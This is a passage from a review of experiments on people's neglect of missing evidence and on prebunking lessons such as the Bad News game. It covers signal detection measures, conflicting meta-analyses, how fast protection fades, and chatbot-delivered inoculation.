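People may fail to allow for missing evidence because they don't think of it, or because they think of it but don't know how to correct for it. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports an experiment designed to distinguish these two explanations. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number that agreed with their guess, adding others only if needed to make up three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

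In one round, people who had guessed high saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers must both have been below 100, so the best guess for each was 70. The four visible numbers average 130, and including the two 70s lowers the average to 110. The mean estimate was 119. A control group saw the two missing numbers displayed as 70s, and its mean estimate was 110.

Few participants corrected halfway for the missing numbers, although an estimate of 119 might suggest that they did. Enke worked out which rule best matched each person's answers. About half of the participants followed a rule fairly consistently, and 87 per cent of these either allowed for the missing numbers exactly or ignored them completely.

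Several further tests suggest that the missing numbers often didn't come to mind. Most people could do the necessary calculation, since nearly 80 per cent gave the right answer when Enke asked directly for the average of a set of draws that were all above 100 or all below it. People ignored the hidden numbers about as much when the computer hid them at random instead of selecting them, although they could have assumed that those numbers averaged 100. Difficulty understanding selection therefore doesn't fully explain the error. People also ignored the hidden numbers more often when the visible ones were harder to add up, apparently because the arithmetic took up their attention. A chatbot that gives two dozen facts in nine minutes may have the same effect.

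The most direct test added a one-line hint, in the instructions and on the screen, to pay attention to the numbers that the computer had not shown. Enke measured neglect on a scale from 0, for someone who fully allows for the missing numbers, to 1, for someone who ignores them. The hint lowered the median from 0.50 to 0.10 and the mean from 0.50 to 0.30. A hint had also helped in earlier experiments with a slightly different task. Since the mean did not fall to zero, Enke concludes that some people who notice the selection still struggle with its logic.

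Brenner and colleagues' students had a reminder at every case and were still biased. The likeliest explanation is that Enke's participants, unlike the students, knew what to substitute for the missing evidence. Once they remembered that a number was missing, they could replace it with 70. The students knew that the other side had arguments, but had no simple way to convert that knowledge into a number of votes. A reminder therefore probably helps most when people know what evidence is missing and roughly what it would show, and chatbot users seldom know this.

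Experience may not teach people to allow for missing evidence. Enke had one group practise on six tasks and told them the correct answer after each pair, but they neglected the missing numbers as much as people who had no practice. In earlier experiments, people who saw two other participants' estimates largely stuck to their own.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a more hopeful result from a simpler game. One player had a piece of information and could reveal it or keep quiet. These players revealed good news and withheld bad news, so the other players should have treated silence as bad news. Many of them were not sceptical enough unless they had repeated feedback. People may learn more easily from silence than from a selection of facts, because silence is easy to notice. But the woman who buys the tea is unlikely to get feedback. If she sleeps well,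 she can't tell whether the tea was responsible, and nobody will tell her about the other fourteen studies.

### When readers know how much is hidden

People make some allowance for missing evidence when they know how much a speaker had to choose from. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports a game with the same structure as the tea example. A sender saw pieces of evidence about an unknown number and chose which to show a receiver. The sender wanted the receiver to guess as high as possible but could not invent evidence, while the receiver wanted to guess correctly. In different versions, the sender could show at most one or three pieces, from a pool no larger than that limit or a pool of ten or fifty. Receivers knew both the limit and the size of the pool.

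Most senders picked the evidence that served them best. A minority refused to show high evidence when the true number was low, which made the messages more informative than if everyone had picked the best. Receivers rightly became more sceptical as senders had more evidence to choose from, but they still guessed too high in every version. Their errors were about as large when the sender had held evidence back as when the sender had chosen the best from a larger pool. Choosing the best caused more error overall because senders did it far more often.

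Other experiments also found that readers struggle to reason about what others chose to show. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could reveal two features of something instead of one disclosed more unfavourable information, because they expected receivers to become suspicious about any feature they left out. Receivers did not become more suspicious. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found strong selection neglect among people who chose investments after learning how other people's investments had turned out. The bias was worse when those other people were more sophisticated.

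The results also bear on laws that require sellers to disclose certain facts so that they can't hide bad news by staying silent. Farina and colleagues point out that requiring a fixed amount of evidence achieves little when speakers have a large pool to choose from, because they already show as much as they can and pick the most favorable. A rule that chatbots must cite at least six studies would not have helped the woman, who got six. Farina and colleagues think a direct ban on selection would be hard to enforce, since selection is difficult to detect.

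The experimenters told receivers the size of the pool so that wrong beliefs about it could not cause any mistakes. In ordinary life, often only the speaker knows this figure. The woman would have to guess whether the chatbot had found its six favourable studies among ten or fifty.

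## What prebunking teaches and whether it sharpens judgement

Most prebunking lessons train people to recognise manipulation techniques rather than to look for missing evidence. The best known is Bad News, a browser game that people had played more than a million times by the end of 2022.

### A session of Bad News

In the game described in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023), the player produces fake news and tries to attract as many followers as possible while staying credible. Two meters show the player's followers and credibility, which both depend on the player's choices, especially which of several made-up stories to share.

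The player earns a badge for using each of six strategies: impersonating people, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. The player loses if their credibility falls to zero and wins by using all six strategies first. The final score is the player's number of followers. A session takes about 15 minutes.

The game doesn't rebut any particular claim, so it is a technique-based inoculation. Its weakened dose is misinformation that players make themselves. The hope is that someone who has invented a conspiracy theory to gain followers will recognise the method when other people use it. A shorter game about COVID-19, Go Viral!, works in much the same way but has only three strategies: fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories.

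In 2019, Roozenbeek and van der Linden tested the game Bad News by putting a voluntary survey inside it. Before and after playing, people rated the same five news items from 1 (not at all reliable) to 7 (very reliable). The items looked like Twitter posts and headlines. Two reported real events, and the researchers made up the other three, each to illustrate one technique from the game. More than 14,000 people took part. Ratings of the false items fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, which the researchers considered a meaningful difference, while ratings of the true ones changed by no more than 0.04.

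The survey had no control group, so it can't show how much ratings change just from people seeing the same items twice. The false items also closely matched the lesson. For example, players had just practised impersonation, and one item was an impersonation.

### Why catching more false items is not enough

A player who decides that all news is fake will catch every false item in such a survey, but will also reject every true one. Researchers therefore need to look at both kinds of item to tell whether a lesson has improved people's judgement, and they have not always done so. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that two earlier teams had asked people to rate true news but had left those ratings out of the main analysis or out of the paper. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies with 85,373 participants, covers how credible people find misleading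 content and how likely they are to share it, but neither outcome measures changes in their belief in accurate content.

Counting correct answers on both kinds of item doesn't solve the problem, because two people can get the same score when one believes everything and the other believes nothing (*News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition*, 2026).

Signal detection theory can separate good judgement from general suspicion. Applied to news, it assumes that each item gives a reader some impression of how true it is. True items seem truer on average, but some sound unlikely, and some false ones sound reasonable. The reader accepts every item above some cut-off point and rejects the rest. A more suspicious reader has a higher cut-off, and so rejects more false items but also more true ones. A reader can reduce both kinds of error only by getting better at telling true items from false ones.

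*How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), the published plan for a meta-analysis, gives the two standard measures. Accepting a true item is a hit, and accepting a false one is a false alarm. The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1 and 16 per cent about −1.

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

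c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is discernment, which signal detection researchers usually call discrimination or sensitivity. It is 0 for a reader who is guessing and rises as it becomes easier for them to tell true items from false ones. The second, c, the criterion, measures response bias. It is 0 when a reader rejects true items as often as they accept false ones, and positive when they lean towards rejecting items.

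Suppose that a class takes a prebunking lesson. Before it, the students catch 60 per cent of false items and wrongly reject 20 per cent of true ones. They therefore accept 40 per cent of the false items and 80 per cent of the true ones, so d′ is z(80%) − z(40%), or 0.84 + 0.25. The lesson changes their results as follows:

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| False items caught | 60% | 75% |
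| True items wrongly rejected | 20% | 35% |
| Discernment (d′) | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.29 | 0.14 |

The students catch many more false items because they have become more suspicious, but their discernment has fallen slightly. On a test with equal numbers of true and false items, they would get 70 per cent right both times. If they had caught 75 per cent of the false items and still rejected only 20 per cent of the true ones, d′ would have risen to 1.52.

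How much harm this suspicion does depends on how much of what people read is false. If 100 of every 2,000 items are false, the students will reject 15 more false items after the lesson, but also 285 more true ones. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that rejecting the truth can also do more harm than believing a falsehood. For example, someone who doubts sound evidence on COVID-19 vaccines may go unvaccinated, which they consider more harmful than believing that 5G masts cause the disease.

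People also tend to be too suspicious already. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 papers with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants generally rated true news as much more accurate than false news, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. A lesson that only raises suspicion would therefore add to the more common mistake, which is doubting true news.

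### The evidence on the games, reanalysed

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used these ideas to reanalyse earlier studies of the games. They looked for experiments that had people rate both true and false items and whose raw data they could get. Five of 41 possible papers qualified, one on Go Viral! and four on Bad News.

Because people had answered on seven-point scales, the researchers could treat each point on the scale as a possible cut-off and combine the results. This gave a discernment score from 0.5, which is guessing, to 1, which is perfect. It is roughly the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. They scored suspicion from −1 to 1, with positive numbers for people who lean towards rejecting items. These are the results of three experiments that had control groups, with later scores averaged where people took several tests:

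| Group | Discernment before | Discernment after | Suspicion before | Suspicion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 96 players | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Control, 102 people | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Bad News, 58 players | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| Control, 60 people | 0.87 | 0.86 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| Go Viral!, 151 players | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Control, 235 people | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

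Suspicion rose much more among players than in the control groups. Discernment hardly changed in the Bad News experiments. It rose in the Go Viral! experiment, but it rose nearly as much among people who hadn't played. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games mainly make people more suspicious of all news.

The large 2019 survey is an exception in Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's own figures. Discernment there rose from 0.88 to 0.91, because people accepted fewer false items and about as many true ones. The two researchers limit their conclusion to tests in which the true and false items were comparable. This limit matters because if a true item reports an event everyone has heard of, hardly anyone will doubt it, however suspicious they become. Growing suspicion then lowers only the ratings of false items, which looks like better judgement.

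The choice of items affected other results too. In one experiment, suspicion rose from 0.21 to 0.36 on one set of news items but only from 0.14 to 0.17 on another, although the game was the same. Maertens and colleagues (2020) found that average ratings of real news fell from 5.71 to 5.30 out of 7 after people played Bad News. They explained that their measure had too few real items to be reliable, and that a related study had found a rise. This is reasonable, but studies that found no harm using few true items have the same weakness.

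### Why the pooled results disagree

Researchers who developed modern inoculation then ran a much larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They used a hierarchical model to estimate the effect in each experiment and the overall effect together. Both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious overall.

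The preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reports the opposite, based on 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. It is a network meta-analysis, which compares several kinds of intervention at once by linking them through their control groups. Inoculation raised d′ by only 0.002 (plausible range −0.13 to 0.14). It raised c by 0.10 (0.01 to 0.21), so people became slightly more suspicious. In the class example, c rose by 0.44, about four times as much.

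The simplest explanation for the clash is that the two analyses pooled different experiments. The network meta-analysis covers almost anything researchers have tried before people judge news, including media literacy tips, reminders about accuracy and payment for correct answers. Only 729 of the 19,260 people in its main analysis had received an inoculation. Its wider analysis, which added measurements from other points in time, included 2,711, plus 1,466 who had received an inoculation with feedback. The network meta-analysis has far less evidence on inoculation than Simchon and colleagues do, although its title suggests a verdict on prebunking in general.

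However, nearly all the evidence that Simchon and colleagues used came from their own research group. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford praises their openness and the quality of their analysis, and says that it moved him towards thinking that inoculation works. But he warns that if the experiments share a flaw, pooling them will carry it into the overall result, however many people took part. For example, if the false items had clear but unrealistic signs of being false, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news. Stafford also mentions an independent study in which people became more suspicious without getting better at telling true from false. That study is less relevant here because it tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, not inoculation games or videos.

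The items in the 2019 survey show how such a flaw could arise. The researchers wrote the false items to illustrate techniques from the lesson and took the true ones from the news. Someone who had learned to look for those techniques would sort these items better, so d′ would really rise on that test. The gain would not carry over to real news in which false stories are calm and true ones are emotional.

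How researchers score answers may also matter, because they have to turn each rating into a yes or a no to calculate d′. For scales with a middle point, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* treated middle answers as missing and excluded participants with missing answers, losing 27.68 per cent in all. Experiments on Bad News used a seven-point scale, so this rule may have removed many of the people who were unsure, and a lesson might help them most. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham avoided the problem by using the whole scale.

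Another review, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, pools 42 studies, and its findings are closer to those of Simchon and colleagues. Inoculation lowered belief in misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised belief in accurate information by 0.20. General suspicion would have lowered belief in both. The review's results also depend on the items that the original researchers chose.

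An analysis by researchers outside both camps could help settle the matter. In December 2024, Pfänder and Altay planned to reanalyse the original ratings from many teams' experiments, measuring d′ and c in the same way throughout. *Belief in & interventions against misinformation* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), their progress report from June 2025, covered 13 experiments, which mostly tested warning labels and literacy tips and included no inoculation games. They said it was not yet clear whether the interventions help people discriminate better or just make them more suspicious. They do not appear to have published a final result.

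For now, the evidence favours the limited claim that technique lessons probably help people sort items like those in the lesson. The lessons may also make people more suspicious, but this is not inevitable. In later experiments with games, players who also did an exercise with feedback showed better discernment than those who only played, mainly because they recognised more of the real news. In the preprint, paying people for accurate answers also raised d′ by 0.20 with no change in c. Some mistakes therefore seem to come from lack of effort, which a lesson on manipulation would not necessarily fix.

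### Techniques that true claims also use

A claim can be true even when it is presented with persuasive techniques. A charity appeal may use frightening language about a real famine, and a health service may cite experts for sound advice. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 finding by Pennycook and colleagues that teaching people about emotionally manipulative language improved discernment only when the teaching was combined with an accuracy prompt, a short reminder to consider whether something is true. One possible explanation is that the lesson draws attention to a claim's style, and people need the reminder to ask whether the claim is right.

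Guo and colleagues tested this idea with a broader lesson. They used a language model to label the persuasion tactics in 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed in 51 languages. Two researchers condensed the labels into 48 strategies and sorted these into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority, appeals to fear and hiding information. The team then wrote a briefing on how common each group is and which groups often appear together. The full version added a reminder that a persuasive strategy does not by itself make a claim false.

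In a preregistered experiment, Guo and colleagues randomly gave 749 American adults the full briefing, the briefing without the reminder, the reminder alone, an accuracy prompt or nothing. People who read about the strategies also practised identifying them in three claims and received feedback. Everyone then rated 20 claims from 1 to 7 for believability and reported how familiar they were with each topic. Seven claims were true and came from news outlets and official sources. A language model had written the other 13, which were false.

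The researchers measured discernment as the difference between a person's average ratings of true and false claims. Compared with no briefing, the full briefing widened this gap by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. It widened the gap by 0.42 points on unfamiliar topics, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.80, but by only 0.04 on familiar ones. The briefing seems to help people who lack the facts to judge a claim directly. That would make it useful with chatbots, since people often ask them about things they don't know.

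None of the briefings made people more suspicious of true claims. Average belief in these was 5.08 or 5.09 in all five groups, while people who had the full briefing believed the false claims 0.23 points less than those who had none. The experiment could have detected general suspicion because it included true claims as well as false ones. On a second measure, the chance that a person ranked a true claim above a false one rose from 76 to 80 per cent, which was only just statistically significant.

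The gain on unfamiliar topics is uncertain because its range comes close to zero and people reported their familiarity after the briefing, which may have affected their answers. About 85 per cent of people finished the strategy briefings and 92 per cent finished the others, so those who stayed for the strategy briefings may have been keener. There is also little direct evidence that people used what they had learned. When they explained their ratings of false claims, they named one of the strategies in 4.1 per cent of cases after the full briefing and 1.3 per cent without it.

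The reminder may be a useful safeguard. When Guo and colleagues gave the same briefings to language models playing the part of American adults, one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, became worse at telling true claims from false ones after a briefing on the strategies without the reminder. Its average belief in true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its belief in false ones did not fall. With the reminder added, its discernment improved. People didn't show the same harm without the reminder, so for human readers it is a simple precaution that hasn't been shown to be necessary.

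"Hiding information" is the strategy closest to a one-sided accurate answer. But all the manipulative claims in the experiment were false, so the results don't show whether knowing about this strategy helps people judge a true claim that leaves something out.

### Real messages in 12 countries

Inoculation can also be tested against messages written by real campaigners. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues, 2023) did this with 6,816 people and 20 real tweets by opponents of climate science and climate action. Before seeing the tweets, some participants read one of six short inoculations about what to remember when they met misleading information on climate change.

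One of the six inoculations described the agreement among climate scientists, and another explained why those scientists deserve trust. A third openly discussed the advantages and disadvantages of climate measures, and a fourth connected climate action with a range of moral convictions. The fifth prompted people to judge information by its accuracy, and the sixth was meant to evoke positive feelings about acting on climate change.

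The tweets made people's feelings about climate measures less favourable by 0.33 standard deviations, lowered their belief in climate change by 0.16 and reduced their ability to tell true from false statements by 0.14. Spampatti and colleagues found almost no evidence that any of the inoculations protected people, and the inoculations' effects were all below 0.20.

Five of the six paragraphs did make people more motivated to resist persuasion, by 0.11 to 0.26 standard deviations. But more motivation need not bring more resistance, as Compton noted about threat, and a paragraph on the trustworthiness of scientists offers little help against a tweet about the cost of a carbon tax. None of the paragraphs gave people practice in recognising a technique, so the result is stronger evidence against short messages than against games.

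In the final test, people judged whether statements about climate were true or false, and, unusually, some of the true ones favoured delaying climate action. Campaigners against climate measures often exaggerate legitimate concerns, such as high costs, so a claim that a particular measure would raise household bills may be true. In most tests of prebunking, the true items are ordinary news, so people can do well by rejecting anything that resembles the other side's case. Here, doing that would mean rejecting the true statements about costs along with the false ones.

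## How long protection lasts and how far it carries

Most experiments on prebunking test people within minutes of the lesson. But someone who takes a lesson in September may not need it until spring, and the message they face then may look nothing like the lesson's examples. The evidence suggests that protection weakens within weeks and is also weaker when the message or setting differs from the lesson.

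### A month after the lesson

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 Americans, some of whom were followed for about a month. The researchers compared three explanations of why protection fades. The first, based on McGuire's theory, is that people's sense of threat wears off, and with it their motivation to resist. The second is that people forget what the lesson taught. The third, which the researchers proposed, is that motivation helps people learn and remember the lesson, but how long protection lasts depends mainly on memory. Which explanation is right affects whether a reminder should warn people again or teach them again.

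One experiment tested whether a written lesson could protect people against a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans are causing global warming. The lesson told people that climate scientists agree and warned them about false petitions. People estimated what share of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change (the correct figure is 97 per cent). Among people who had no lesson, the average estimate fell from 84.3 to 79.5 per cent after they read the petition. Among people who had just read the lesson, it rose from 84.7 to 92.1 per cent. The lesson therefore both countered the petition and taught people the fact that the petition disputes.

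Another experiment used the Bad News game and asked players how reliable they found misleading posts. The other three used a short video about emotionally manipulative language. Viewers then rated how manipulative they found ten social media posts, each shown at random in either an emotional version or a neutral version with the same message. The score was the difference between the ratings of the emotional and the neutral posts.

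These are the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who had no lesson. The figures for the video come from the last experiment:

| Lesson | Straight after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant |
| 30-second video | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 |

The text lost about half of its effect in eight days and more than 60 per cent in 29. The game lost about two-thirds of its effect in nine days. But nearly half of the game experiment's participants dropped out before the final test, which left about 135 people per group instead of the planned 220, so the experiment could easily have missed a small remaining effect. It also scored only the misleading posts, so some of the game's large initial effect may be the general suspicion that Modirrousta-Galian and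 Higham describe.

The video's effect appeared to last longest, but probably because everyone in the last experiment rated posts straight after watching, and answering questions about a lesson helps people remember it. When the researchers tested separate groups at each point, so that nobody had this extra practice, the effect stopped being significant within two weeks. Other researchers found that the same video's effect faded within 48 hours. The claim that a video can protect people for a month therefore applies to people who take a quiz as soon as it ends.

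Maertens and colleagues suggest that the text's protection lasted longer because it dealt with one issue, so people had little to remember and could easily recognise the petition when they saw it. A lesson about techniques covers more, so people may find it harder to remember or to connect with what they are reading. Lessons about chatbots will mostly have to teach techniques, so their protection may fade sooner.

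In all three formats, the effect seemed to fade fastest at first, as memories do. McGuire had guessed that a refutation needs a few days to work. John Banas and Stephen Rains, who pooled earlier inoculation experiments in 2010, found that people resisted about as well after a moderate delay as right after the lesson, but less well after two weeks. Neither pattern quite matches the newer results. However, protection was weaker after a few weeks in both the older and newer experiments, though the climate text still had an effect in its last test, at 29 days. A test of a warning about chatbots should therefore include a follow-up several weeks later.

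### What a reminder has to contain

A booster is a reminder or repeat meant to keep an effect from fading. In the last video experiment, Maertens and colleagues showed people a second video about nine days after the first. One group saw the original again. A second saw a threat booster, which used emotional music and warned about manipulative content online but did not explain how the manipulation works. A third saw a memory booster, which repeated the explanation without the music or the warnings. The rest saw an unrelated video.

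The table gives the results at 29 days, again in standard deviations. Protection is relative to people who had no lesson at all, while memory and motivation are relative to people who had only the first lesson:

| Second video | Protection | Gain in memory of the lesson | Gain in motivation to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.23 | – | – |
| Original repeated | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Threat booster | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
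| Memory booster | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Only the memory booster clearly added protection. No booster, including the threat booster, significantly increased motivation. The threat booster video, a warning with no new content, had no detectable effect on how people felt, what they remembered or how well they judged the posts. Because the video did not renew people's sense of threat, the experiment doesn't show that renewing it is useless.

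Memory doesn't fully explain the protection either. People who watched the original video again remembered the lesson slightly better than those who saw the memory booster, but had little more protection than people who got no reminder. If protection depended only on how much people remember, repeating the video should have worked at least as well as the booster. The music and warnings in the original may have distracted people the second time, or the booster may have explained the technique more clearly. The memory test was also rough, as answers to its 12 questions were only loosely related to one another.

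Results for the other two formats were mixed. At 29 days, the effect was 0.48 for people who had read the climate text twice and 0.28 for those who had read it once, but the difference wasn't significant. As a booster, some Bad News players later played a five-minute version in which they chose three techniques to revise. They remembered the original game much better than players who had no booster, but the researchers could not detect any protection at 29 days.

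People who remembered more of a lesson tended to resist better in every format. Maertens and colleagues take this as evidence that memory is the main cause of lasting protection. The evidence is reasonable, but attentive people may remember more and also judge posts better for reasons other than memory. The boosters are a stronger test because the researchers assigned them at random, but only one gave a clear result.

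### What the referees objected to

In the *Peer Review File* that the journal published, one anonymous referee thought the comparison with vaccination was no longer fair, because childhood vaccines work for years while some of these effects were small after a month. The referee was concerned that the public might come to believe that real vaccines wear off as quickly. The referee suggested describing the lessons as "providing information" or "gaming", and also objected to "long-term" in the title.

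Maertens and colleagues kept both terms. They replied that psychologists have used the word "inoculation" since the 1960s, that it describes the procedure rather than how well it works, and that memory researchers call anything beyond a few seconds "long-term." But they added a passage saying that psychological inoculation protects people less than a vaccine does and wears off sooner. In the same reply, they predicted that more than five boosters would make the effects last for many months, though none of their experiments gave anyone more than one.

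John Banas, who signed his report, was much more enthusiastic, but he doubted that the threat booster could ever have worked, because people who feel threatened still need some arguments to think through. The researchers agreed in the final paper. His point is useful for anyone designing a reminder about chatbots, because a notice that repeats "be careful" is much like the threat booster.

Another referee pointed out that the video experiments measured whether people could spot manipulative wording, which true posts can also contain. The researchers changed their description of the measure to make this clear. The opposite problem matters more for one-sided answers, because calmly worded posts counted as neutral in these experiments regardless of what they left out.

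### New arguments, new posts, new techniques

McGuire's 1961 experiment on health truisms found that a refutation alone gave no protection against new arguments when the attack came soon afterwards. In Banas and Rains's meta-analysis, refutations protected people about equally well against arguments they had covered and arguments they had not. Researchers call protection against the uncovered arguments umbrella protection. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) gives the average effect in that meta-analysis as 0.43 standard deviations.

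The finding is encouraging, but it concerns new arguments about the same topic. If someone has read a defence of yearly check-ups, anything that makes them surer of the case for check-ups should help against every argument on the other side. A lesson about a technique doesn't defend a particular belief, so it has to help people with topics it doesn't mention, and ideally with other techniques too. Roozenbeek and colleagues use "umbrella protection" to mean protection against new examples of a technique people have learned about, and "cross-protection" to mean protection against techniques they haven't.

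They tested both with surveys inside Bad News. Most earlier tests of the game had used posts that researchers wrote so that nobody could have seen them before. In these surveys, 1,216 players rated the reliability of real misinformation before and after playing. Six of the posts each used one of the techniques from the game. One announced a "horrific TV show inspiring suicide". The survey also included a false post about the coronavirus and two real news posts.

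The average reliability rating of the seven misleading posts fell from 2.58 to 2.22 out of 7, or 0.37 standard deviations. This is about the size of the effect on invented posts, so players could apply what they had learned to misleading posts from real life. The average rating of real news also fell, from 5.35 to 5.18. Roozenbeek and colleagues don't think this drop is alarming, because people still rated the real news as fairly reliable and it is sensible to check more than one source, but that defence works only if people go on to check. The study also had no control group, and players saw the same posts twice.

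Another 968 players rated the accuracy of four true and four false headlines before playing and eight different ones afterwards. The false headlines did not use any of the game's techniques. Their average rating fell from 2.52 to 2.41, or 0.10 standard deviations, and the rating of the true headlines did not change.

Even this small effect depended on the headlines. The researchers randomly chose which of two sets each player rated first, so they could compare ratings of the same headlines by people who had played and people who hadn't yet. Those who had played rated the false headlines 0.25 points lower in one set but 0.04 points higher in the other. Roozenbeek and colleagues call the overall result partial cross-protection and find it encouraging. It only weakly supports the hope that a lesson on emotional language or trolling will help people with a very different problem, such as missing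 evidence.

### Advertisements on YouTube

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five videos, each about a minute and a half long, for *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). These included the one on emotional language. The others covered incoherent arguments, false dichotomies (presenting two options as if there were no others), scapegoating and attacks on a person instead of their argument. Each video warned viewers about misinformation, explained the technique and gave harmless, funny examples, such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

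The researchers first tested the five videos in online experiments with 5,416 Americans, who watched one of them or a neutral video and then rated ten posts. All five made people better at recognising the technique, with effects ranging from 0.28 standard deviations for scapegoating to 0.68 for false dichotomies. Even in the same session, the videos had smaller effects on people's judgement of which posts to trust (0.10 to 0.32) and their choice of which to share (0.10 to 0.22), and some of these effects were not significant.

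Next, the team ran two of the videos, on emotional language and false dichotomies, as advertisements on YouTube. About 967,000 people watched one. Within 24 hours, YouTube showed a random 30 per cent of the viewers a headline and asked which manipulation technique it contained, with four possible answers. One headline presented better education and dealing with street crime as the only two choices. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen a video.

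Viewers did slightly better. The effect was 0.09 on Cohen's *h*, which measures the difference between two percentages. If half of the people would have answered correctly without the video, this means about 4.5 more correct answers per hundred. The result narrowly missed 0.10, which the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest effect worth having. The video on false dichotomies passed that threshold at 0.13, but the one on emotional language reached only 0.05, although it had done well in the laboratory.

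An effect of this size could still matter across millions of viewers, because showing an advertisement costs little. But viewers answered one question within a day, so the test did not measure whether the effect lasted into the following week. Every headline in the test contained a manipulation technique, so it also could not show whether viewers became more suspicious of ordinary headlines.

### What people share

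Recognising a technique is useful mainly if people then behave differently. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tested this in two preregistered field studies on Twitter, now called X. They listed 967,640 users who followed accounts that had posted misinformation, then ran advertisements with either the video on emotional language or a control video about how children learn. They expected people who saw the video on emotional language to post and retweet less fearful or angry material and fewer links to unreliable sources.

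There was no meaningful change in either study. In the first, 0.47 per cent of tweets with links led to unreliable sites in both the treatment and control groups. In the second, the few significant differences in emotional language were the opposite of what the researchers expected, and were probably due to chance.

The most likely reason is that few people in the study saw the video. To protect privacy, Twitter showed advertisements to only a random 30 per cent of the users on an advertiser's list, and only about a quarter of those saw one. Roozenbeek and colleagues estimate that about 7.5 per cent of the people in the study could have benefited, but did not know which ones. If the video had made its viewers share a tenth fewer unreliable links, the whole group's total would have fallen by less than 1 per cent, or about 300 links out of 39,000, which is too small a change to detect. The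 studies therefore don't show whether the video was useless or was useful but seen by too few people. A follow-up survey was meant to check whether viewers had learned the lesson, but it produced only 68 valid answers.

The researchers also show how easily someone could report a success or a failure from such data by choosing which period to analyze. They compared the two groups over several periods, from the whole study down to an hour on either side of the campaign's start, and found significant effects in one direction, in the other or none at all. Over the whole study, most of the emotions they measured differed significantly between the groups, but they don't believe the video caused this, since its effect fades within 48 hours.

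### Lessons given by chatbots

In most of this research, people judge posts, headlines or articles, which don't change in response to the reader. Two recent experiments used conversation to teach the lesson, but not to test whether it worked.

Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, built a website called MindFort with a chatbot named Forty. Forty pretends to believe a misconception, such as that daily brushing damages teeth, and gets the user to disprove it while trying not to supply the answers. When one participant said that the harm depended on the toothpaste, Forty asked how they could find out which toothpastes were abrasive, and the participant came back with an answer. The chatbot tries to make people find their own arguments, which McGuire thought a good defence should do, whereas a written refutation gives them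 the arguments.

The experiment included 61 people in its analysis, each of whom covered four topics. They talked to Forty, a chatbot, about one topic, read an essay supporting the true belief on another, and wrote refutations of four misconceptions on a third. They had no lesson on the fourth. Straight afterwards, they read a persuasive essay that misused citations to attack the belief, and rated their certainty on a 15-point scale before and after reading it. Certainty fell by 2.18 points with no lesson, 1.80 after reading, 1.62 after writing and 0.50 after talking to the chatbot.

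The chatbot's large apparent advantage has only mixed statistical support. A test of all four conditions together found no significant difference. In direct comparisons, the chatbot beat having no lesson, but its advantage over reading and writing was not significant. Szabó and colleagues then adjusted for how easily each person was persuaded, by comparing that person's result after each lesson with their result without one. After this adjustment, the chatbot did significantly better than reading and writing.

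This adjustment should not have mattered, because subtracting the same number from two of a person's scores doesn't change the difference between them. The result probably changed because the researchers had also removed extreme scores, or because they used a different form of the test. When they allowed for differences between people and between topics in a single model, the chatbot's advantage over no lesson shrank to 0.32 points and was not significant. Certainty also fell much more on some topics than others. The experiment shows that a chatbot can give an inoculation lesson that people find engaging, but it included too few people to show that the chatbot protects them better than an essay does.

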